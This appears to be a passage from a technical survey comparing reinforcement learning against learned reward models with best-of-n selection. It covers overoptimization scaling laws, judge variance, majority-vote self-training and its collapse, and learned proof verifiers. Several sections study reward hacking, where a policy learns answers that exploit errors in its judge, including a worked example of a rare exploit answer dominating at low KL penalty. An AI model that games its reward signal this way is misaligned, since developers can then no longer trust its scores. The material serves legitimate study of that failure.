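
*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the foundational comparison of training and best-of-n. It used GPT-3 models and a broad set of instructions. A 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold judge and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs to serve as proxy judges. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with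 PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

They tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point, measuring the distance as d = √KL. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, but the curves had different shapes. The constants a and b below are positive, and their values depend on the method and the proxy judge. The last three rows follow from the formulas.

| | Best-of-n | Training |
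|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d · (a − b · d) | d · (a − b · ln d) |
| Distance at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | a²/(4b) | b · e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain has gone | 2 times the peak distance | 2.7 times the peak distance |

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and the curve then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The curve for training is less reliable near the start, where its formula implies an infinitely steep rise.

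The gold score peaked higher with larger proxy judges. For training, a could stay the same for every judge size, with only b shrinking as the judge grew. Training the judge on more data also helped, but judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the smaller one, so it gained less, and its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

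Training used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. Its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, while the divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. The two methods look much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. At first, training needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but it later reached a higher peak gold score.

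This last result is the best evidence in the study for training over selection, because it shows a real advantage on the gold judge's scores. But it comes from one family of models and one set of PPO settings. The gold judge also made mistakes. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", it gave 0.48 to the best-of-10 answer, "A sponge", and 0.55 to the best-of-30,000 answer, which was about potholes.

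Gao and colleagues think gold scores fell mainly because of answers unlike those the proxy judge was trained on. Random noise in the proxy's scores doesn't explain the decline. If a judge's errors were independent of quality and both were normally distributed, a higher score would always mean higher expected quality, though by less than the score suggests. With equal variances, each extra point of score would mean half a point more expected quality.

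One remedy is to collect new comparisons during training and refit the judge. Suppose the developer does this in k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the curve for training implies a final gain of

d · (a − b · ln d + b · ln k).

The extra term, b · d · ln k, is largest for policies that move a long way. It grows slowly with the number of rounds. The researchers expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

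Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty. It raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, as the theory predicts, but did not improve the gold score. For the gold score, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. In a forum discussion of the paper, Gao, writing as leogao, expressed less confidence in this finding than in the others, and reported that the same pattern had appeared in other environments but not with some other training settings.

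### Whether KL divergence is a fair yardstick

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to measure how strongly a method optimizes against the judge, because a policy can change a lot without affecting either score, and a small change in the right place can affect both. If KL divergence did measure this, their results would make training look wasteful and risky.

Buck (2022) wrote in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* that training on human feedback seemed no worse than filtering a model's outputs. A commenter called davidad disagreed in a December 2022 discussion on the AI Alignment Forum. In ordinary text, features that impress a rater, such as careful-looking reasoning, tend to go with features that matter, such as consistency with the facts. He argued that filtering preserves this correlation, while training can break it by teaching the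 model to produce the impressive features directly.

Buck replied that the target of training with a KL penalty is the starting policy multiplied by exp(r/β), which also only reweights existing answers. Another commenter, Erik Jenner, pointed out that changing a model's parameters can do something that selection cannot. His example was a pair of correlated normal variables. For illustration, suppose the judge's score and true quality each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Three policies can then reach the same average score.

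| Policy | Gain in score | Gain in quality | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.9 |
| Optimum of the penalised objective | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Raising the score and leaving quality alone | 3.24 | 0 | 7.0 |

The optimum preserves the correlation, as selection does, and reaches the score with the least KL divergence. A training run that misses the optimum might produce the policy in the last row, which has a higher divergence. But a harmless policy that also switched from British to American spelling would have a higher divergence too. Extra divergence at the same score therefore justifies a closer look but doesn't measure damage.

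Sam Marks, another commenter, suggested how training might end up in the last row. He imagined a model that can only adjust how much it relies on three modules, which produce text that is true and persuasive, merely true, or merely persuasive. If a rater rewards persuasiveness and the third module's text is the most persuasive, training will make the model rely on that module entirely. Paul Christiano answered that, with a KL penalty, this can happen only because the model cannot represent the optimum. Marks doubted that his example explains the overoptimisation seen in experiments, because overoptimisation also occurs with best-of-n.

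The optimum of the penalised objective can be worse than selection if the judge makes a huge error. LawrenceC described a million normal sentences with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence with a score of 100,000. Choosing at random among the sentences that score above 99 returns the adversarial one about once in 10,000 tries. Under the penalised objective, β would have to be above about 7,200 to keep the adversarial sentence's probability below a half, but a β that large would raise the average score of the normal sentences only from 50 to 50.1. Capping the scores at 100 is an easy precaution that would solve the problem.

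Gao and colleagues' data partly settle the dispute. At equal proxy scores, training and best-of-n had similar gold scores, so most of training's extra divergence didn't lower quality. This supports comparing methods at equal scores from the judge, or directly on a gold judge. Buck, who cited the result, doubted that it is much evidence about the long term. davidad objected that the gold judge stands in for a rater's quick verdict, while he was concerned with how far such verdicts differ from what people would conclude after long deliberation.

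LawrenceC noted that training routinely finds sentences more than 30 nats away from the original distribution. Best-of-n would need roughly 10¹³ samples to move that far, so developers never see how best-of-n would behave at that distance.

### How far the judge's data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the gain depends on the number of comparisons used to train the judge. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the KL divergence, they find that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

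√(min(ln M, K)).

The formula comes from a model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The best of n draws is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, and selecting it requires a divergence of about ln n nats. A policy with a divergence of K nats can therefore gain about √(2K) standard deviations, which explains the K part of the formula.

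The data set a similar limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. In the model, nobody knows anything about the rest, so the most a policy can do is pick the best of the answers that appeared in the data and suit the prompt. If a fraction p of all answers suits a given prompt, the full bound is

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should be about ln(pM). With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, this is 8 nats. A smaller budget wastes some of what the judge knows, and a larger one invites overoptimisation.

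A test of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and proxy judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. It measured which n gave the highest gold score for each proxy, using 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b · √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line.

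The experiment shows that returns to data diminish sharply. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. It is less certain that the gain follows a square root. For the smallest judge, a curve based on ln M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. With larger judges and clean labels, the square root fitted significantly better. The experiment increased M only by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the results may differ for a developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts.

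Aouad and colleagues repeated the test with an idealised version of training, in which they weighted each of the 8,192 answers in proportion to exp(r/β), as in the formula for π*. They found the same pattern, but left training a real policy to future work. Reweighting 8,192 answers can't produce a divergence of more than ln 8,192, or about 9 nats, from the uniform mixture of them. Training reaches much larger divergences, and whether the rule holds there is an open question.

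The theory also underestimates a good judge because it treats any answer outside the data as unknown. A reward model can generalise from the answers in its data to similar new ones, and when this works, gains above the bound are possible.

### What training needs from a judge

If a judge ranks all answers correctly, best-of-n with that judge picks the best of the n answers, however small the gaps between their scores. But small gaps can slow the training of a policy on those scores.

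Suppose we replace the judge in the running example with one that scores correct answers 0.31, ordinary wrong answers 0.30 and the exploit 0.29. This judge always ranks correct answers above wrong ones, so best-of-24 is now right 99.5% of the time. But with β still at 0.1, the optimal trained policy is right less than 22% of the time, because a score advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by only 1.1.

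*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the judge's scores have low variance over the answers a policy is likely to write, the objective is nearly flat around the starting policy, so training is slow. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower bound increases tenfold.

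So training a policy against a perfectly accurate judge can be arbitrarily slow. Razin and colleagues also construct a judge that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly but trains the policy quickly, because it scores one very good answer far above all the others. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every answer. The result is also only about speed. Accuracy still matters because, over a long run, the policy is more likely to learn exploits if the judge is inaccurate.

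Multiplying every score by 60 would fix the invented judge above by restoring the gaps between its scores. Rescaling does not help when a judge's scores span a wide range but most of that range separates nonsense from sensible text. A policy that already writes sensible text would then get almost the same score for all its answers. Dividing by each group's standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, enlarges these small differences, but also the judge's noise.

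Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold judge. They trained five judges on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made another judge by compressing the gold judge's scores without changing their order. They then put all the judges on a common scale and measured the following.

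| Judge | Score variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold judge with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold judge | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the judge with compressed scores raised the gold score much more slowly than training on less accurate judges did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy judge could raise the gold score faster than training on the gold judge. With longer training on a proxy, the gold score levelled off sooner than it did with the gold judge, and sometimes fell.

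After one pass, the variance of a judge's scores correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold score, while accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations cover only a handful of judges, including one designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so their exact values mean little. In practice, a judge should be tested on answers from the policy it will train, because judges that did well on UltraFeedback but badly on the policy's own answers worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

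The best judge also varied across policies. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest score variance produced the largest gains on its own scores for every policy. But it was inaccurate, and the gold scores did not rise as much.

In a larger study, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap between a judge's value for selection and its value for training. They started with Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter chat model, and compared four reward models, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. At each size, one learned from UltraFeedback alone and the other from a mixture of datasets. RewardBench tests how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. Before training, Tülu 2 scored 46.0 on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems from earlier, and averaged 56.8 over all 11 benchmarks.

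| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

With UltraFeedback data, using the larger judge increased the gain from best-of-16 sampling by 4.5 points, but it increased the policy's average score after PPO by only 0.6 points. The policy trained against the judge with the highest RewardBench score had the lowest average score.

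The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the best-of-16 figures cover only tasks with long written answers, while the PPO average also includes tests that preference training hardly affects, such as multiple-choice questions on facts. The average also hides a real benefit for mathematics, as GSM8K scores rose by five points with the larger UltraFeedback judge. But the choice of tests can't explain the RewardBench results, which agree with Razin and colleagues' finding that accuracy alone is a poor guide to a judge's value in training.

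*RewardBench 2* (2025) describes a newer benchmark with the same limitation. Its scores helped to identify bad judges, but the decent ones, which scored from 49.8 to 68.5, produced about equally good policies. Policies did significantly worse when the judge came from a different base model or had been trained on different prompts than the policy.

The choice of prompts also mattered in Ivison and colleagues' experiments. With a 70-billion-parameter judge, training on prompts from GSM8K's training set raised the policy's GSM8K test score from 46 to 62. The 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback judge did worse with these prompts than with prompts from UltraFeedback, probably because it generalised poorly to questions unlike its training data. Targeted prompts therefore help only if the judge is reliable on them.

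## Checking whether the trained policy is better than its judge

After training, the judge will usually score the policy's answers higher than before. This shows the optimiser worked, but not that the policy is better than its judge. Testing the three senses of surpassing a judge requires different baselines, and every test requires a measure of quality that does not depend on the judge.

| Claim | Baseline | Measure |
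|---|---|---|
| (a) The policy acts better than the judge's model does | The judge's model doing the same tasks | An exact checker, human readers or an unrelated gold judge |
| (b) One answer from the policy beats best-of-n | Best-of-n from the starting policy with the same judge, at several values of n | The same |
| (c) The policy's answers are better than the judge's scores can show | An earlier version of the policy that the judge scores about the same | Experts or a checker that can see what the judge misses |

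A developer can test claim (a) by repeating the comparison from before training, with the trained policy in place of the starting policy. If a gold judge scores the results, it should not share a base model or preference data with the judge, because it may then make the same errors.

For claim (b), the useful figure is the smallest n at which best-of-n matches the trained policy. In the running example, best-of-5 already beats the policy trained with β = 0.3, by 66.9% to 64.6%. The policy trained with β = 0.1 beats best-of-n at every n, but its lead over best-of-24 is too small to detect with a few hundred prompts.

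Running both systems on the same tasks makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose that on 300 tasks, only the trained policy succeeds on 40, only the baseline succeeds on 20, and both succeed or both fail on the rest. The trained policy's success rate is then 6.7 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 2.6 points.

Claim (c) is the hardest to test, because the judge can't be used to test it. Experts could compare 400 pairs of answers from two versions of the policy without knowing which is which. If they prefer the later version 60% of the time, with a standard error of 2.5 points, while the judge's verdicts split evenly, the policy has improved in a way the judge can't detect.

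### How a policy can overtake its judge

The usual explanation is the generation-verification gap. In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. From 3, 7, 8 and 25, one way to make 76 is 25 × 3 + 8 − 7. Checking this takes three operations, while finding it could require searching 7,680 combinations of order, operation and brackets.

A developer can measure the gap by letting the judge filter the starting policy's answers. Suppose the policy is right 20% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then 69% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 49 percentage points. If the judge accepted 90% of wrong answers too, only 20% of the accepted answers would be correct, the same as without filtering.

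A proof checker is the limiting case because it cannot write proofs at all. If the judge is Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, a policy that proves a single theorem already satisfies claim (a), but claim (b) still needs testing. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean to reward individual proof steps during training, whereas earlier work used it to check whole proofs. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that the reliability of such a checker does not change as the policy improves. The weak point is the translation into Lean, because Lean will accept a valid proof of a mistranslated theorem.

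A policy can also become more accurate than its judge if the judge's errors are independent. For example, two judges might each give the right verdict 70% of the time. Judge A errs at random, so over many samples correct answers get an average score of 0.7 and wrong answers 0.3. Training therefore pushes the policy towards correct answers, and it can end up almost always right. Judge B is always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest, so a policy trained against it ends up right on about 70%. Both judges score the same on an accuracy test, but judging the same answers several times can distinguish them, because only A's verdicts change.

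Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove the equivalent result for votes. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the policy gives the correct one with probability ρ. The chance that the majority of m samples differs from the policy's more common answer is at most

exp(−2m · (ρ − ½)²).

This shrinks quickly as m grows, but the more common answer may be wrong. With 101 votes, the majority is right 98% of the time if ρ = 0.6 and wrong 98% of the time if ρ = 0.4.

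Training can also make rare answers common enough to find by sampling. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on a hard one from 1 in 10,000 to 5%, the chance that 24 samples include a solution rises from about 0.2% to 71%. This only works if the easier problems require some of the same methods as the hard one.

A judge that learned to spot mistakes in easy solutions may also spot them in hard ones, which would let training continue on unlabelled problems. This will fail if hard solutions go wrong in ways that easy ones do not.

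### What the detour through a judge adds

Training a judge on a set of comparisons and then training a policy against it tends to give a better policy than training on the comparisons directly with DPO. This is puzzling because a judge cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and sampling new answers from the policy adds none. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why it happens in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

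They first prove that under ideal assumptions it gives no advantage. DPO fits the scores r(y) = β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) to the comparisons, while the detour fits a reward model r and then trains towards the policy proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). If the reward model can represent exactly the same scores as the policy can, both methods find the same r. Putting it into the second formula gives

π₀(y) · π(y)/π₀(y) = π(y),

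which is the policy that DPO had already found. The proof assumes perfect optimisation and a model flexible enough to represent the best policy.

In experiments by Swamy and colleagues, training a policy against a reward model worked better than training it directly on human comparisons. They trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. They trained one policy on the human comparisons with DPO. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint, then drew 25 summaries of each post from the policy and ran DPO on the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. This second method is called online training because the policy learns from its own new answers. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. Online training also improved a policy that had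 already been trained with DPO on the same comparisons.

The researchers then tested other explanations for the difference.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training takes more steps | Give both methods the same number of steps | Online training still won |
| Online training stays closer to the starting policy | Use the same penalty for both | Online training still won |
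| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Add prompts, for nearly three times as much data | Hardly any further gain |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Use only comparisons between one policy's answers | Online training still improved the DPO policy |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | Compare a reward model's rankings with those from a policy's own probabilities | The reward model was better, even on familiar kinds of answer |

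The last explanation is true, but it doesn't explain why two models with the same data and starting checkpoint should differ. Swamy and colleagues attribute the difference to the generation-verification gap. In their maze example, a judge can learn from a few comparisons that a path is good if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction. If simple rules take less data to learn, the comparisons may be enough to learn a good judge but not a good policy. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy that the judge's rule implies, so it searches only policies that are best for some simple rule.

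Summarisation seems to have such a gap, since a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries in best-of-n almost as well as one of the same size. If the explanation is right, online training should also lose its advantage when judging is no easier than acting. The researchers tested this in two ways. When they limited summaries to two words, online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. A judge would then have to learn the reference for every post, and a policy that had learned the references could copy them. Online training brought no improvement in this second test.

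Both results fit the theory, but they also fit simpler explanations. The reward model in the ROUGE-L test had no access to the reference summaries, so it was probably a poor judge, which would not help under any theory. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement. The ROUGE-L test did leave some room, since an extra round of DPO raised the score slightly. Swamy and colleagues describe their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it, which seems fair. Their baseline is another policy trained on the same comparisons, so the experiments help explain the value of a judge but do not settle any of the three claims about surpassing one.

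### A labeller no larger than the policy

An older experiment, first published in 2023, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) replaced human labellers with Google's PaLM 2 models. The policy was the smallest PaLM 2 model, fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. A PaLM 2 labeller compared pairs of summaries, the researchers trained a reward model on its choices, and reinforcement learning trained the policy on the reward model's scores. Human raters then compared the trained policy's summaries with those of the fine-tuned starting policy.

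| Labeller | Agreement with people's choices | Trained policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Large PaLM 2 | 78.0% | 71% |
| Smallest PaLM 2, the same size as the policy | 62.7% | 68% |

The difference between the two win rates is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). A labeller that disagreed with people on more than a third of clear-cut pairs was therefore almost as useful for training as a much better one. We would expect this if many of its errors were independent.

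Some of the errors were systematic, however. The smaller labellers tended to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Lee and colleagues therefore asked each question twice, reversing the order of the answers, and averaged the results, since repeating the same order would not have removed the bias. But averaging over several sampled explanations made the labels worse.

The summary results do not establish claim (a), because the same-sized labeller was a general instruction-tuned model and the raters never compared the policy's summaries with the labeller's own. For the larger labeller, the main comparison also leaves out imitation, which did well in Sharma and colleagues' experiments.

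In a second experiment, on requests for helpful dialogue, the labeller was the same checkpoint as the starting policy. It scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training, with no separate reward model. Raters preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. The starting policy is the judge's model acting directly, so this result supports claim (a). It doesn't support claim (b), because there was no comparison with best-of-n, or claim (c), because nobody checked whether the labeller could still rank the trained policy's answers. The trained summarisers wrote longer answers than the baseline, but they stayed ahead after a correction for length.

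### From easy problems to hard ones

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether judging skill carries over to harder problems. They used the MATH dataset, which contains competition problems rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. They trained policies and process reward models using solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3 only, then tested them on 500 problems across all levels.

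The judge was useful for selecting answers. The researchers added up its scores for all samples that gave the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total. A 34-billion-parameter policy reached 52.5% this way with 1,024 samples per problem, while simple majority voting over 256 samples gave at most 46.0%. The advantage was greater on harder problems. In a programming test, a judge trained only on introductory exercises raised a policy's success on interview-level problems from 6.0% to 10.7% with best-of-16.

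The evidence from training is weaker than its best-known result suggests. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained against the easy-problem judge, with questions from all levels, reached 34.0%. The best earlier model of its kind, which had used supervision from all levels, reached 33.0%, or five fewer problems out of 500.

| 7-billion-parameter policy | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
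| Before reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| PPO, easy questions, final answers only | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| Iterated DPO, easy questions, with the judge | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| PPO, all questions, with the judge | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The test has 262 hard problems, so the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% means three more were solved. Training on hard questions also brought no visible benefit, since training on easy questions alone did equally well.

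The trained policy also fails a version of test (b). A majority vote over 16 answers from a similar policy without reinforcement learning scored 38.6% with no judge. The experiment shows that a judge trained on easy problems can help select answers to harder ones, but it gives little evidence that training on the judge's scores produces a policy that does better than selection.

### Training on majority votes

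More recent work removes the separate judge. In *test-time reinforcement learning*, the policy answers each question many times, and its most common answer is treated as correct. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, drew 64 answers to each question, gave a reward of 1 to those that matched the majority and 0 to the rest, and trained on 32 of the 64. They trained on each benchmark's own questions and used the true answers only for testing.

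Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. It fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Training on MATH-500 with the true answers worked only slightly better than training on votes.

The most important comparison is with a vote over the starting policy's answers, because selecting with this judge would return the winner of that vote. A single answer from the trained policy was right more often than a vote over 64 answers from the starting policy on every benchmark tested, which is direct evidence for claim (b). Training used far more computation, but adding more answers to the vote would probably not have closed the gap, because a large vote settles on the starting policy's most common answer.

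A policy trained to agree with a majority vote can beat that vote, but only if learning on some questions changes the majority answer on others. If the majority answers never changed, the policy could at best learn to give them every time, which would only tie with the original vote. The trained policy's own majority vote improved during training, which suggests that learning on some questions did change the majority on others.

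Zuo and colleagues offer a second explanation, which they call a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote was right on only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Suppose 64 answers include ten that share one wrong result, five that are correct, and 49 scattered wrong answers. The vote picks the shared wrong result, but the 49 scattered answers still rightly get a reward of 0, so 77% of the rewards are correct. However, the ten answers that get a reward of 1 are all wrong, and the five correct ones get 0. High reward accuracy therefore doesn't mean the policy is learning to solve that question.

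Part of the gain probably came from learning to present answers properly. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the average answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter base model shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, while accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%. Wang and colleagues later used the instruction-tuned version of that model, which already scored 46.8% on the AMC competition problems, compared with 28.6% for the base model. Their variant of the method raised the score to 55.9%. The policy mostly learned to reliably give the answers its initial vote had already found, and only occasionally solved other problems.

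The method's gains also depend on what the model can already do. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports a gain of 21.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 but only 0.3 points on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles where the model initially scored 1.5%.

### When self-judging collapses

He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority votes as the reward. At first it did as well as a copy trained on the true answers, but then its accuracy fell while its agreement with the votes kept rising. They varied the temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples, and nearly every run eventually declined. The most stable settings lasted about 1,000 steps.

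The formula for the penalised optimum shows why majority voting reinforces itself. An answer that matches the majority gets a reward of 1, so each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% reaches 99% after five updates, whether or not it is correct. Real updates move the policy only part of the way, but in the same direction. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how correct answers can die out this way. Once they stop appearing among the samples, they can no longer win the vote.

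Rewarding a model's confidence has a similar effect. He et al. trained the small model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding answers to which it assigned high probability. Its most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the answer stayed the same and its probability increased.

Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable over 600 steps, but training on 512 or more collapsed. The researchers think that with few problems, the model adjusts its answers to those problems without changing much else. This may be why test-time training on small benchmarks looks safer than training on votes in general.

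One experiment used 32 problems on which almost all the initial votes were wrong. Training on these votes still improved the model's results on AIME 2024 and AMC. The model could not have learned the correct solutions from wrong votes, so it must have learned something more general, perhaps a better answer format. A gain on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the judge was right about the training problems.

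Wang and colleagues ran the standard voting method on five small models and six benchmarks, and reported results from the last checkpoint of each run instead of the best one.

| Benchmarks | Improved | Ended below the starting policy | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competitions and MATH-500 (20 runs) | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| GPQA and MMLU-Pro mathematics (10 runs) | 5 | 4 | 1 |

A reward for confidence did much worse, with 11 of 30 runs collapsing. Wang and colleagues' own method makes smaller updates when the vote is close, and it matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of the 30 cases. It protects against votes that might have gone differently with another sample, but not against a clear majority for a wrong answer, which nobody can detect without outside information. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) handles weak majorities differently, by rewarding an answer only when the agreement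 is strong and by also using the samples to mark some answers as unlikely.

Self-judging works better when the model has to check an answer and not just agree with it. He and colleagues had models solve Countdown puzzles and then, with a different prompt, decide whether their own solutions were correct. They measured the results with an exact arithmetic check. The verdicts' accuracy dropped around step 200, as the policy began to exploit the judge, but then recovered while true performance kept rising. An instruction-tuned model's score rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The same model served as judge and starting policy, so this result supports claim (a) on a task where checking is far easier than solving.

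The result depended on how well the model could follow the checking instructions. The instruction-tuned model succeeded with both prompts the researchers tried, but the base model succeeded with only one.

### Provers trained against learned verifiers

Proofs in ordinary language are a harder test, because checking them takes mathematical skill and no exact checker works on them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model as a verifier for such proofs. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for fatal flaws, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs.

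A verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws it listed. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the listed flaws were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's score. On held-out proofs, the second model's average score for the quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scoring of proofs did not become less accurate.

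The prover started from the verifier's weights. It had to write a proof and then assess it, with 76% of the reward depending on the proof and 24% on the assessment. Without such training, a model asked to do both in the same answer tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found mistakes.

As the prover improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to find. Shao and colleagues responded by running the verifier many times on each new proof, checking the flaws it reported, and training the next verifier on the results. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

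Repeated checking relies on the errors being independent. If a single pass finds a certain flaw 20% of the time, eight passes miss it 17% of the time, and 64 passes almost never do. If the verifier cannot recognise the flaw at all, more passes don't help. False alarms also add up. If each pass wrongly rejects a correct proof 5% of the time, a rule that requires every pass to accept would approve the proof 66% of the time with eight passes and only 4% with 64, so the reported flaws should be checked too. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses this rule with eight passes.

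Mathematicians graded the final competition proofs, so the scores do not depend on the verifier's judgment. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. It combined the trained prover with an extensive search that kept 64 candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised them for up to 16 rounds. The results show that a learned verifier can guide a system to proofs that experts accept. However, they do not separate the effect of training from the effect of the search, and claim (b) requires that separation.

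A smaller prover gives some idea of how much the search contributes. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained first to imitate proofs from DeepSeekMath-V2 and then by reinforcement learning from a grader. According to *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the model scores 40.0% on the benchmark IMO-ProofBench with a single proof. It reaches 56.9% when it writes many proofs, merges them over several rounds and picks a winner by comparing them in pairs, using about 22 times as many tokens. The trained model judges those comparisons itself, and selection still adds a good deal to what training achieved.

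## Checking whether the trained policy is exploiting its judge

An error in the judge does harm only when the policy writes an answer that triggers it. Best-of-n draws every sample from the starting policy, so it rarely triggers errors that require very unusual answers. Training keeps changing the policy it samples from, so it can end up producing answers that the starting policy would almost never write.

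### Exploits too rare for selection

If the starting policy in the running example gave the exploit once in a billion answers instead of once in 1,000, and every score stayed the same, best-of-1,000 would return the exploit for about one prompt in a million. A developer would need around a billion samples per prompt to make the exploit a likely result, so best-of-n sampling would not reveal the flaw at any practical value of n.

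The policy that maximises the penalised training objective can still produce the exploit almost every time. It multiplies the odds of the exploit relative to a correct answer by exp(0.1/β). With β = 0.004, this factor is e²⁵, or about 72 billion, which more than makes up for the exploit's rarity.

| β | Correct | Exploit | Judge's average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.90 | 1.61 |
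| 0.005 | 29.2% | 70.8% | 0.97 | 14.54 |
| 0.004 | 0.3% | 99.7% | 1.00 | 20.65 |

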